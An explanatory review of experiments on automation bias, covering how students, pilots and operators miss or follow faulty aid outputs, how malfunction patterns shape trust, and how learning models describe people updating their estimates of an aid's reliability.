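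The 3% overstates how alert the unaided students were. They got only 82% of the ordinary events right, but for the six events the aid missed, Skitka counted any response as noticing the event, even pressing the wrong button. The same lenient scoring applied to both groups, so the comparison between them is fair.

Overall, the aid raised the number of correct responses from about 84 to about 89, because the gains on ordinary events outweighed the losses on the 12 where it was wrong. But a student who followed the aid every time would have scored 88, so the students with both the aid and the perfect gauges did hardly better than the aid alone. They caught between five and six of its 12 errors but made about five mistakes of their own where it was right.

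### Were the students relying too much?

Students let more of the aid's wrong instructions through than its misses. If looking took effort, the reverse should have happened, because the wrong instructions took fewer looks to catch. A gauge stayed in the red for 10 seconds, so a student had to look about 400 times in the session to find every gauge event without help. That would have caught the four gauge events the aid missed (the other two misses were triangles on the map, which a student could see coming). To catch the six wrong instructions, a student only had to look each time the aid gave an instruction, which it did 94 times.

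Looking does not seem to have taken much effort, either. The students without the aid had to watch everything themselves, yet they did not differ significantly from the aided students in how well they kept the circle lined up or how difficult they found the session. In Sanchez's combine simulator, the students who missed the one exceptional error had usually saved more by steering than they lost in the collision. A similar saving is hard to find here, so most of the commission errors look like real over-reliance. However, Sanchez's participants lost acres for each mistake, whereas Skitka describes no penalty for errors, and a student who is there for course credit may not find even an easy check worthwhile.

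The students followed about two in three of the aid's wrong instructions, but not because they overrated it. In the questionnaire afterwards, they put its reliability at about 81% for announcing events and 82% for giving the right instruction, when both figures were 94%.

Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (r = 0.44) and more commission errors (r = 0.66). Students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors of both kinds (r = −0.35 and −0.44). Skitka's commentary at one point includes the reverse claim, that those who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but the correlations don't support it. They also don't show that suspicion prevented errors, because students who checked the instructions would have found more of the wrong ones and so given a higher estimate.

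### An engine fire that was not there

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the old dials. The simulated flights included misleading automated messages and events that the automation failed to handle. These pilots also made both kinds of error, missing events that the automation missed and following it when it was wrong.

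The best-known event was a false engine-fire warning. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) recounts that the pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400. Before the flight, the experimenters reminded the pilots that five other indicators could show an engine fire. When the engine-fault alert system announced a fire in flight, virtually all the pilots shut down the engine, although the other indicators gave them no reason to.

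The pilots' own answers suggest that shutting down the engine was a mistake. On the questionnaire after the flight, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Shutting down a healthy engine might otherwise have been a reasonable precaution, because an engine fire is so dangerous, especially if the warning system is nearly always right.

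Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots explaining their decisions were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. Crew interviews could therefore mislead incident investigators, because a pilot who never looked at the other indicators could sincerely describe how they had confirmed the fire.

Aviation Today mentions another study, in which 75% of crews with automatic-sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with traditional paper checklists. The article gives neither the number of crews nor the details of the fault, so the comparison is only suggestive. Unlike the false fire warning case, though, this study included a group of pilots who faced the same problem with less automation.

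### Not looking, or looking and not believing

An aid probably leads to omission errors because people who expect it to alert them to events have less reason to look for themselves, and when it misses one, nothing prompts them to look.

Commission errors could happen in two ways. People may follow the computer's instruction without looking at anything else, or they may see that the gauges disagree but discount them because they think the computer is more reliable. A larger or better-placed gauge might help in the first case, but would do little in the second, where the person has already seen the gauge and decided not to believe it.

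Skitka tried to separate the two explanations with written scenarios that made the conflict between the computer and the gauges impossible to miss. In the first, 70 students imagined hearing a bang and smelling smoke in a twin-engine aircraft. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, while the gauges showed engine 1 running normally and engine 2 failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, which varied the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges and the distance to the nearest airport (close or far).

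Students favoured neither the computer nor the gauges overall. Their average was 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), whereas discounting the gauges would have moved it towards +1. They generally went with whichever source was more reliable, and the distance to the airport made no difference.

The scores formed two clusters, at about −0.33 and +0.33, which Skitka takes as a sign that some people lean towards automation and others towards gauges. But in six of the 18 versions, the computer and the gauges were equally reliable. A student who always chose the more reliable source would score exactly 6/18, or +0.33, by favouring the computer in every tie, and −0.33 by favouring the gauges. So the clusters may only reflect how students broke ties, in which case they aren't evidence about whether anyone would follow a computer over a more reliable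 gauge.

Two further scenarios tested whether people simply prefer doing something to doing nothing, because the aid in the flight program always recommended action, while the gauges often implied that none was necessary. In one, 69 students decided whether to stop a car with a possible engine fault. In the other, 61 students decided whether to shut down a nuclear reactor that might be overheating. For half of each group, the computer reported the problem and the gauges showed nothing wrong. For the other half, this was reversed.

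There was again no general preference for the computer (averages of −0.01 and 0.04), but there was a preference for action. In the reactor scenario, students sided with the source that called for a shutdown in slightly more than two-thirds of their choices, whether that source was the computer or the gauges (η² of about 0.34). The preference was stronger when an overheating reactor would endanger people nearby. In the car scenario, it appeared only when the driver was in a safe neighbourhood and could stop without personal risk.

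Some of what looks like obedience to a computer may therefore be caution. The pilots with the false fire warning had to choose between acting and not acting, and ignoring a real fire would have been terrible, as with the reactor. The flight program could help test this explanation, because students told to press the wrong button during a real event had to choose between two actions. If they followed those instructions as often as the ones given when no action was needed, a preference for acting could not fully explain their behavior. Skitka does not report the two separately.

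Skitka concludes from the scenarios that people who make commission errors mostly fail to look. That is probably right about the students in the flight program. They knew the gauges were perfect, so it would have been very odd for them to see a gauge contradict the aid and still follow the aid. The scenarios are weaker evidence, because people answering a written question are told what they would otherwise have to notice and can take as long as they want. The pilots also gave the sensible answer on paper, but they had acted differently in the simulator.

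The pilots' false memories of signs that were absent suggest that they didn't consciously overrule the normal readings, since pilots who had done so should remember that the readings were normal. But the memories don't show whether the pilots failed to look at the display or glanced at it and saw what they expected. A record of eye movements, like the one Wickens and colleagues made for drone pilots, would help to answer this, although someone can look straight at a gauge without taking in what it shows.

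### A second person, a reminder and a warning

An airliner has two pilots, so the second might catch what the first overlooks. Skitka tested this with 144 students on the same flight program, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, the "pilot" handled the joystick and buttons. The "co-pilot" shared responsibility for watching the instruments while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

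The experiment also varied what three groups of participants were told about checking the aid. The first group was told that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map. The second was told that they must check every instruction. The third was also told to check every one, and that people tend to rely too much on such aids and make omission and commission errors as a result. Half the participants saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid.

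The aid again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. On average, participants made 1.85 omission errors, and neither the second person nor the instructions nor the reminder made a significant difference to that number. They made 3.25 commission errors, and only the kind of instructions had an effect:

| Instructions | Commission errors, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid | 3.84 |
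| You must check the aid | 3.31 |
| You must check the aid, and here are the errors people make | 2.59 |

The explanation of the errors reduced commission errors by about a third compared with the ordinary instructions, though participants who received it still followed more than two in five of the aid's wrong instructions. Skitka also reports that the explanation worked significantly better than the bare order to check, but this result is doubtful. The reported averages and standard deviations imply an F of about 4 for the effect of instructions, if the groups were of equal size, while the report gives 12.8. With the lower value, the explanation still beats the ordinary instructions, but its advantage of 0.7 errors over the order to check could easily be due to chance. The study is therefore not good evidence that naming the bias is what helps.

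The failure of the "Verify" reminder is less surprising. It appeared beside every instruction, right or wrong, so it didn't show which ones needed checking, and people soon stop reading a label that never changes.

The lack of any benefit from a second person is harder to explain. Participants overlooked about 31% of the events that the aid missed. If two people each overlooked 31% independently, both would overlook the same event only about 10% of the time, and a pair would make about 0.6 omission errors instead of 1.85. An improvement that large should have shown up clearly with 48 pairs and 48 people working alone, but an improvement of about half an error could easily have gone unnoticed.

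So the partners were not acting as two independent watchers. One reason may be social loafing, the tendency to make less effort on a shared task. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which three-person groups made more than twice as many errors as people working alone when spotting brief flashes on a screen. Another possible reason is that both partners relied on the same aid and stopped looking at the same times. A partner who had no multiplication problems to do and only watched the gauges might have done better, but few cockpits have someone with only that job.

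NASA ran a parallel simulator study with two-person professional crews, who also made both kinds of error. The study included no pilots flying alone, so it cannot show whether having a second pilot reduced errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick later published the student results in a journal article, again concluding that pairs did no better than students working alone and that training reduced only commission errors.

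If both kinds of error come from not looking, timing probably explains why instructions change commission errors but not omission errors. When the aid tells a person to act, someone who has resolved to check knows exactly when to do it. To avoid omission errors, the same person would have to keep scanning the gauges for the whole session without a prompt. This explanation doesn't require any difference in how people weigh the evidence once they see it. It also means that an explanation at the start of a session is poorly suited to preventing omissions. Practice in which the aid really fails might do more.

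### Making people answer for their performance

The NASA group had more success with accountability, at least with students. In one experiment, students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors than students who were not. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) also linked a sense of accountability to more checking and fewer errors among both students and pilots.

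In the glass-cockpit study by Mosier and colleagues, telling professional pilots that they were accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Afterwards, the researchers found that pilots who reported feeling accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors.

Professional pilots may feel responsible for the flight whatever an experimenter tells them, so the extra accountability may have added little. The questionnaire result also has several possible explanations. Careful pilots might both check more and feel more responsible, without either causing the other. Or catching the automation's errors may have led pilots to rate their own diligence more highly. The result is weak grounds for airlines to remind crews of their responsibilities, because the experiment's own attempt to increase accountability failed.

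### Do more flying hours mean fewer errors?

Mosier's group found that more experienced pilots were more susceptible to omission errors, in which pilots fail to catch what the automation misses. This comparison can't separate flying hours from age or from the kinds of aircraft people have flown, but it gives no support to the idea that experience protects against these errors.

Riley's comparison, in which pilots relied on a faulty aid more than students did, points to the same conclusion. Sanchez objected that the task was too unlike flying to bring out a pilot's habits. That objection would be stronger if the pilots had behaved like the students, because if an unfamiliar task removes professional habits, something else has to explain why the two groups differed.

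One simple explanation is that experienced people may rely on a new aid in the way that was justified with their old equipment. Automation in an airliner rarely fails, so a pilot learns over many years to believe its messages and to assume that all is well when there are none. A laboratory aid that may fail several times an hour is far less reliable than anything the pilot has used, and a short session gives little time to unlearn the expectation. A student has less to unlearn. Sanchez explained the farmers' slowness to accept alarms in much the same way.

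That remains a guess, because nobody in these studies measured how often the participants' own equipment had failed. Parasuraman and Riley stressed in 1997 that large differences between individuals make the use of automation hard to predict. The average difference between pilots and students therefore poorly predicts what a particular pilot will do.

### Army aviators and what they said about trust

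If experience doesn't predict reliance well, people's own reports of how much they trust a system might. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), a study from the US Army's aeromedical laboratory, tested this with 17 military aviators who averaged about 2,190 flight hours. Each aviator completed four trials of about five minutes each, in which they had to monitor systems, answer communications, track a target and manage resources all at once.

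The aviators could hand any of these jobs to automation whenever they liked. If their performance fell too low, they also received a prompt to switch it on. The researchers call accepting this prompt "compliance", but it differs from acting on an alarm because the aviator is handing over work, not responding to a reported fault. They measured reliance as the share of time the automation was on.

Before the trials, the aviators completed a questionnaire about their general tendency to trust automation, and after each trial they rated their trust in this system. Those who tended to trust automation more gave the system higher ratings (p = 0.047). But neither score significantly predicted how long they used the system, whether they switched it on themselves or whether they accepted the prompts.

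The task and the workload predicted use of the automation much better. Aviators handed over resource management at some point in 59 of 68 trials and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They accepted prompts to switch the automation on more often when they felt busier. Their workload ratings averaged 20.8 when they accepted and 15.9 when they did not. They also tended to leave the automation on longer when they had chosen to switch it on themselves than when a prompt had suggested it.

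This fits the fire-warning study, where pilots' questionnaire answers did not match their actions, and the combine experiment, where farmers and students reported similar trust but checked alarms at different rates. Still, a sample of 17 people is too small to show that trust is unrelated to use. With so few people, a correlation must reach nearly 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship. It is safer to conclude that trust scores did not reliably predict which aviators would use the automation.

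The automation was set to be 70% reliable in two of the trials and 90% in the other two, and the aviators used it about equally at both levels. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both levels may have seemed good enough. The aviators may also not have noticed the difference. They had only five minutes at a time to judge it while doing four tasks, and the researchers had lowered the reliability by adjusting response delays and the limits within which the automation kept each task, which created faults less obvious than a false fire warning.

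Each additional 10 percentage points of time with the automation switched on was associated with about one more point on the task score. But the automation did not make the work feel easier, and Ranes and colleagues think the aviators kept watching it while it worked. Skitka's students also found the flight program no easier with the monitoring aid, yet they had largely stopped checking its instructions, so a report of high workload does not prove that someone is still monitoring the automation.

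Flight hours did not predict the aviators' scores. Ranes and colleagues infer that experience alone does not shape how people use automation, but they tested performance rather than use. Two aviators could get the same score even if one left the automation on throughout and the other did everything by hand.

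## Failures in a row, failures at intervals and long faultless runs

The Army aviators used their automation about equally whether it was 70% or 90% reliable. A reliability percentage doesn't show when the errors occur. An aid that is right in 180 of 200 uses might fail once in every ten uses, or it might work perfectly 180 times and then fail 20 times in a row. The second aid has probably broken, and an operator who kept treating it like the first would be making a mistake.

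### Malfunctions in a row and malfunctions at intervals

To test whether operators make this distinction, Itoh, Abe and Tanaka (1999), in *Trust in and use of automation*, compared malfunctions in a row with malfunctions separated by normal operation. A continuous run greatly lowered operators' trust. They eventually stopped relying on the automation even in conditions it could handle easily, and this lasted longer after longer runs.

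Isolated malfunctions did not lower trust significantly. After one or a few of them, some operators stopped relying on the automation in conditions that were difficult for it, but their trust soon returned once it worked normally. As isolated malfunctions added up, operators seemed to react less to each one.

In *Dynamics of Trust in Automated Systems Dependent on Occurrence Patterns of Malfunctions*, Abe, Itoh and Tanaka (2000) kept the total failure rate the same whether malfunctions came in succession or at intervals. They inferred trust from behaviour such as how long operators took to decide and how often they intervened. Successive malfunctions again reduced trust, while spaced ones had little effect.

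This reaction can be sensible. Suppose that a working aid errs 5% of the time, that a broken one errs half the time and stays broken, and that the operator is initially 99% sure the aid is working. One error raises the chance that it is broken from 1% to about 9%, and three errors in a row raise it to about 91%. But if nine correct answers follow the first error, the chance falls below 0.1%, and another error still leaves it below 1%. After a continuous run of failures, the operators stopped using the aid for easy jobs as well as hard ones, which also makes sense if the aid is broken.

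In their second experiment, Abe and colleagues compared operators with little and with a lot of experience after a run of malfunctions. The experienced operators quickly regained the trust they had lost, while the trust of the others fluctuated and settled only gradually. A few failures are a small part of a long record, which may be why the experienced operators recovered quickly. They may also have learned that such trouble passes. But experience does not always speed up adjustment. In the combine simulator, the farmers took longer than the students to accept reliable alarms.

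The same researchers, Abe, Itoh and Tanaka, later tested a run of failures in a driving simulator in *Dynamics of Drivers' Trust in Warning Systems* (2002). People drove at 80 km/h behind a vehicle that braked hard once in each of 15 trials. A collision warning worked in the first six trials, failed in the next three and worked again in the last six. For eight drivers the failures were false alarms, and for nine others the warning did not sound when it should have.

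Six good trials after the three false alarms, drivers still trusted the warning less than they had at the beginning and still took longer to brake when it sounded. Three misses lowered trust even more than three false alarms did. When the warning failed to sound, drivers also braked later than they did with no warning system. That comparison is not quite fair, because they always drove without the system last, after they had seen the vehicle in front brake hard at least 15 times.

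These groups are small, and the statistical tests count each trial as a separate observation, as Sanchez's did for each event. Nobody in the driving experiment had the same three failures spread out, so the experiment shows that a cluster can do lasting damage but not that spacing would have prevented it. In *The more you know*, Kraus (2019) found that an isolated malfunction during a simulated automated drive lowered drivers' trust temporarily.

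### A steady aid and a poor lookout

A well-known experiment appears to support the opposite advice about bunched errors. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any it missed.

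The share of malfunctions that the routine detected stayed constant for some participants, either low or high, and switched between low and high every 10 minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with a constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people with an alternating one. The number of failures can't easily explain this, because an alternating routine should fail more often than one that is always good and less often than one that is always bad.

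When monitoring was the only task, people detected the failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied, so they were evidently able to see them. With two other tasks to do, they looked elsewhere, and they had little reason to look back at a routine that behaved the same way from one ten-minute period to the next.

Alternating an aid's reliability bunches its failures into the bad periods. Abe and colleagues found this bunching harmful in the Tokyo experiments, which measured trust and use of the automation, while Parasuraman and colleagues found it helpful in the flight simulation, which measured whether people caught the automation's failures. Doubt can reduce trust and use but improve detection. Lee (1992) provides some direct evidence for this in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a dissertation on a simulated pasteurisation plant, where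 operators looked more often at the automatic controllers they did not trust. So the same cluster of failures could make operators trust an aid less and supervise it better. None of these studies showed both effects in the same people, and the tasks were different, but the findings don't conflict.

The earlier objection to the word "complacency" applies to only some of these participants. If the routine caught nearly every malfunction, a person who also had to steer an aircraft could reasonably leave it unchecked. People whose routine always had low reliability are harder to excuse, since checking would have revealed missed malfunctions most often for them. They may have accepted a poor aid as normal, whereas people whose aid varied in reliability kept seeing that it could be better or worse.

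### The first failure after a good run

The combine experiment gave partial evidence for a first-failure effect. Many accounts of trust in automation predict that the first error will reduce trust most when it follows a long faultless run. The pasteurisation experiments are a common source for this idea. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, describe one that Lee published with the psychologist Neville Moray. Participants ran two pumps and a heater, and could control each by hand or leave it on automatic. They completed 60 trials over three days, including 10 for training, and rated their trust after each one. A pump responded inaccurately on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slowly while everything worked and dropped sharply after each fault.

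This shows that a failure lowers trust far more than a success raises it. It doesn't show that a failure lowers trust more after a good run than among many other failures, because both faults came after a good run. The second followed 13 trials without a fault, and trust still fell sharply.

In a better test, run in Berlin and reported in *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey trained 88 engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. When something went wrong, an alarm came on and an aid proposed a diagnosis, such as a blocked valve. The students could accept the diagnosis at once or first check it by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs, each of which then showed its reading for 10 seconds. They also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared. The experimenters told them the aid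 was highly reliable but imperfect, and warned them always to cross-check its diagnoses.

Half the students received a wrong diagnosis at the start. In both halves, students then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one, after which the session ended.

In the group with 20 correct diagnoses and no early failure, trust rose over the session and then fell sharply after the failure, to slightly below its starting level. In the group with an early failure, trust fell at once and was still low after five correct diagnoses. It recovered slowly over the next ten but never reached the other group's level. The second failure lowered it again, but by less than the first. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, draw the same broad conclusion as Lee and Moray, that failures have stronger effects than good experiences.

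The early failure also affected what students did. The table shows how many accepted the final wrong diagnosis, out of 22 in each group.

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 (27%) | 3 (14%) |
| One failure at the start | 0 | 2 (9%) |

Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail earlier followed it and made the error, compared with two of the 44 who had. Only 11 people made the error, and by an exact test a difference this large would occur by chance about 5% of the time, so a replication with a larger sample would be useful.

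These results count against the popular version of the first-failure effect, in which a long faultless run lulls people. Among students without an earlier failure, half as many accepted the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones as after 5. Reichenbach and colleagues found no significant effect of the length of the run. With 22 people in each group, they could have missed a moderate effect, but there is no sign of one in the direction they expected.

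Checking was also stable. Students who had met an early failure opened 97% of the readings they needed to verify a correct diagnosis, and the others opened 92%. This gap persisted for all four half-hour blocks, even though trust slowly recovered and the early failure's effect on the trust ratings had nearly worn off.

The experiment also helps show whether people who follow a wrong message fail to look at the evidence or look and dismiss it, which the pilots' responses to the false engine fire left unclear. Of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had opened every one, but four of them could not correctly recall the readings afterwards. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow when the display had shown a flow that was much too low. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.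 Of the 77 students who caught the error, just four had trouble recalling the readings.

So judged only by their clicks or eye movements, nearly half of these students would have seemed careful. Habit can't fully explain the error. A person may open the readings out of habit after seeing them agree with the aid many times, but six of those who made the error did so after only 5 correct diagnoses, compared with five after 20.

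### A rule for learning from each outcome

These findings are easier to compare with a model of how people update their opinion of an aid. One of the simplest is the delta rule, which corrects the old estimate by a fraction of its error:

new estimate = old estimate + rate × (outcome − old estimate)

The estimate is the probability that the aid will be right. The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong. The rate, between 0 and 1, sets how far a single outcome moves the estimate. If a person's estimate starts at 0.8 and their rate is 0.2, a failure lowers the estimate to 0.8 + 0.2 × (0 − 0.8) = 0.64, while a success raises it to 0.84.

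This person now sees ten outcomes, three of them failures. A second observer sees the same outcomes but counts all outcomes equally. If this observer also starts at 0.8, and that estimate carries as much weight as five earlier outcomes, four of them successes, the final estimate is (4 + 7) ÷ (5 + 10), or 0.73, whatever the order of the ten outcomes.

| Order of the ten outcomes | Lowest estimate, delta rule | Final estimate, delta rule | Final estimate, equal counting |
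|---|---|---|---|
| Three failures, then seven successes | 0.41 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Failures in third, sixth and ninth place | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Seven successes, then three failures | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.73 |

If experimenters asked for a trust rating only at the end, the same three failures could seem to have done almost no harm or a great deal, depending on how recently they occurred. This recency problem made the final trust ratings hard to interpret in the combine study, where errors came early, late or evenly spread.

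The lowest estimates are relevant to the Tokyo experiments. An operator who is right 60% of the time without help, and who takes over whenever the aid seems worse than that, would take over in both of the clustered orders and never in the spaced one. The estimate also recovers more slowly after a longer run of failures. After three failures, it takes two successes to bring the estimate back above 0.6, and after ten it takes four. If the operator has taken over and no longer sees whether the aid is right, the estimate may not recover at all.

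The delta rule also produces something like a first-failure effect without treating the first failure as special. A failure lowers the estimate by the rate times the old estimate, so the drop is larger for people who think highly of an aid. But a long run of successes before the failure adds little to the drop. Starting at 0.8, five successes raise the estimate to 0.93 and twenty raise it to nearly 1, so the next failure lowers it by 0.19 after five successes and 0.20 after twenty. That would fit the Berlin experiment, where the length of the run made no clear difference. For the observer who counts every outcome equally, a failure lowers the estimate less after a longer run, by 0.08 after five successes and 0.04 after twenty.

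With a rate of 0.2, the rule can't explain all the Berlin results, because twenty successes would have erased the effect of the early failure and the second failure would have caused as large a drop as the first. With a rate of 0.05, over a third of the early drop would remain after twenty successes. The students' slow recovery suggests that their rates were closer to 0.05.

Yang and colleagues' own experiment allows a rough check of the rate. They showed 75 people a series of pictures. Later, in each of 40 trials, they asked which of two pictures the person had seen. The person answered, received a recommendation from an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and gave a final answer. They then learned whether that answer was right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

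| What happened in the trial | Average change in trust |
|---|---|
| Aid right, person right both times | +1.2 |
| Aid right, person wrong both times | +1.6 |
| Aid right, person changed to the right answer | +1.9 |
| Aid wrong, person right both times | −3.7 |
| Aid wrong, person wrong both times | −4.2 |
| Aid wrong, person changed to the wrong answer | −5.0 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that failures affect trust more than successes do, even when failures are common, since their least reliable aid failed 12 times in 40. They are right, but this need not mean that people overreact to failures. Trust ended at about 71 on average. If it was near that level for most of the session, the average failure removed about 6% of the trust people had, and the average success added about 5% of the trust they could still gain. A person who used the same percentage for both, either 5% or 6%, would behave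 in much the same way.

For trust to stay level, a failure must lower it more than a success raises it. If an aid is right four times in five, each failure has to cancel the gains from four successes, or trust would keep rising until it hit the top of the scale. The rule also implies that people with the worse aids, who trusted them less, should have lost less trust at each failure. But Yang and colleagues found no significant effect of the aid's reliability on the size of the changes in trust, though each reliability level had only about 25 people.

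The table also shows an effect that a rule based only on whether the aid was right or wrong leaves out. A wrong recommendation reduced trust significantly more when it led someone to abandon a correct answer than when they ignored it. A correct recommendation raised trust more when it corrected someone's mistake than when it confirmed what they already thought. Two operators with the same aid and the same sequence of errors could therefore form different opinions of it because one of them was better at the job.

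### Which rule fits people better

To choose between learning models, researchers need ratings after every outcome, including during some unannounced changes in reliability. Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022) collected such ratings in *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability*. Students classified ships into six types by applying a set of rules, saw an aid's recommendation and accepted or rejected it. They then learned the right answer and estimated the probability that the aid's next classification would be correct.

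In one experiment, the aid's accuracy switched between 95% and 55% every 40 ships. In another, it began at 90%, dropped to 70%, 50% or 30% for 40 ships and then returned to 90% for the last 80. The students had to work out the changes for themselves.

Researchers later fitted eight models to the ratings of 240 students from these two experiments and an earlier one with the same task. The models included the delta rule, equal counting, three in which people recall a few past outcomes instead of keeping a running estimate, and one in which people change their estimate only when they have strong evidence that it is wrong. The baseline model included no learning.

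Equal counting did badly because it can't reproduce how much more weight students gave to the most recent outcome than to older ones. Among the students whose ratings clearly favoured one model, it fit best for at most 9% in any of the eight experimental conditions. The ordinary delta rule did quite well, but it had trouble matching both the jump after the latest outcome and the slow drift over dozens of ships.

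The best version overall used two estimates, a slow one with a low rate and a fast one with a high rate. In this version, a person normally goes by the slow estimate but switches to the fast one when the two differ by more than a threshold. It had the most support in seven of the eight conditions, and in the eighth it fell short because of one student with an unusual pattern of answers.

The two-speed version could explain why clustered failures lower a person's opinion of an aid much more than isolated ones do. In an illustrative case, the slow rate is 0.05, the fast rate and the threshold are both 0.3, and both estimates start at 0.9. One failure lowers the slow estimate to 0.86 and the fast one to 0.63. The gap is below the threshold, so the person's opinion follows the slow estimate and is still 0.86. A second failure in a row widens the gap to 0.37, so the opinion switches to the fast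 estimate and falls to 0.44. If three successes come between the two failures, the gap never reaches the threshold, and the opinion after the second failure is 0.83.

Itoh and colleagues saw a similar pattern, with heavy losses from a continuous run of malfunctions and little from separate ones. Nobody fitted the model to their results, though, so it can't be said to explain them. Many of the ship-classifying students also reacted strongly to a single error, so their thresholds must have been lower than the one in this example.

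Although one model fit best overall, the best model for individual students varied widely. Depending on the condition, the two delta rules together best described 26% to 61% of the students with a clear result. The model in which people wait for strong evidence best described 9% to 37%, and the baseline with no learning best described 7% to 47%. Some students in the last group may have been bored. The rating slider also reset to 50% before each question, so giving a slightly different answer was as easy as repeating the last one. If the slider had stayed in place, students might have made fewer small changes, and the results might have given more support to the model in which people wait.

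Giving extra weight to the latest outcome was unhelpful within a block of ships. The experimenters had fixed the number of errors in each block in advance, so an error made the next recommendation slightly more likely to be right. The students reacted as if errors came in clusters, which is a good assumption about most equipment and was true of the experiment as a whole.

### Declines that nobody announces

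An operator who counts all outcomes equally will be slow to lower their estimate of an aid's reliability when the aid gets worse. Suppose an aid has been right 90 times in 100 and its reliability then drops to 50%. After ten more outcomes, five of them errors, equal counting gives an estimate of 86%. A person using the delta rule with a rate of 0.2 would, on average, estimate about 54%.

An estimate that reacts quickly never settles. If the aid's reliability stays at 90%, the same person's estimate will typically be about 10 percentage points too high or too low, only because of which errors came last. With a rate of 0.05, it will be off by about 5 points. A person who reacts fast enough to catch a collapse in reliability will therefore have trouble noticing a loss of 5 points, because it is smaller than the usual error in their estimate.

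*Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (2026) examines losses of this size using data from an experiment with 60 people. The aid began at 75% or 90% reliability and lost 0, 5 or 10 percentage points without notice, through either false alarms or misses. The outcome was whether each person had reported a failure within 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 trials.

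People were more likely to report a failure when the loss was larger and when they had watched for longer. As the trials went on, a smaller loss was enough for half of them to have reported a failure. Small losses produced fewer reports when the aid had started at 90% than when it had started at 75%. With the 90% start, it still took a larger loss at 80 and 100 trials for half of the people to have reported a failure.

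The obvious explanation is that people give a good aid the benefit of the doubt, even though a 5-point loss in reliability should be easier to spot in the better aid. Over 100 trials, the loss raises the better aid's expected number of errors from 10 to 15, when chance alone would typically move the number by about 3. For the worse aid, the expected number rises from 25 to 30, when chance would typically move it by more than 4.

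But an aid that is wrong on one trial in four also gives people many more occasions to suspect a decline that has not happened. Some of the extra reports at 75% could be false alarms, since the two aids differed over a range of losses that included no loss at all. Reports also rose more steeply with the size of the loss when the aid had started at 90%, as one would expect if people could more easily tell a real decline from bad luck with that aid. People may have been slower to report a decline in the 90% aid but more accurate in judging whether one had happened.

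All these estimates depend on learning whether the aid was right. The ship-classifying students saw the correct answer every time, but many operators don't. If an aid makes five false alarms and five misses in 100 cases, someone who discovers every false alarm but only one of the misses will think it is 94% reliable instead of 90%. If the aid then begins to miss more, longer exposure will not correct the estimate much, because most of the new errors will also go unnoticed.

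Recovery is slow even when people do see the outcomes. Hutchinson and colleagues found that a spell of low reliability led students to underrate the aid after it had become reliable again. A single fast learning rate could not produce this, because at a rate of 0.2 about 1% of an outcome's influence is left after 20 more ships, and the aid's good spell at the end of the second experiment lasted 80 ships.

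Students accepted more advice when they rated the aid above their own ability to classify the ships. After a period when the aid performed badly, their ratings and their acceptance of its advice matched less closely. A supervisor checking whether operators had gone back to using a repaired system would therefore need to look at whether they accepted its advice, as well as how they rated it.

Dalhousie University's *Most people don't trust automation* describes a more extreme case, in which an aid improved from 50% to 100% reliability over 300 trials. Users' trust kept falling until the end, even after the aid had become perfect. Under either equal counting or the delta rule, their estimate of its reliability would have started rising well before then. Perhaps users dismissed the aid so early that they stopped noticing whether it was right, so its later improvement could not change their minds.

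## Training: does meeting failures in practice change reliance?

Many operators first see an aid fail while using it for real work. Trainers could make it fail earlier, during practice, where a wrong decision does no damage. A spoken warning takes less effort, but warnings did not reduce omission errors in Skitka's flight program.

Elin Bahner, Dietrich Manzey and other psychologists at the Technical University of Berlin tested the effect of meeting failures during practice, using the simulated life-support plant that Reichenbach and colleagues later used. The plant's aid can miss a fault, or it can announce a real fault and name the wrong cause. An operator who follows a wrong diagnosis makes a commission error, even though the alarm was not false.

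### Measuring how much people left unchecked

Researchers need a standard for how much checking is enough before they can call an operator complacent. The Berlin team worked out which readings an operator would have to see to verify each diagnosis, then scored the operator on the share of those readings they opened before ordering the repair. An operator who opened three of four required readings scored 0.75, and one who accepted the aid's diagnosis without checking any scored zero.

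In later experiments, Manzey and colleagues separated useful readings from necessary ones. Operators needed two readings for the simplest faults and three or four for harder ones. For the hardest faults, they also had to change settings in the plant and watch what happened.

People had no diagnosis to verify while the aid was silent, so the team counted how many readings they opened per minute in the two minutes before each fault.

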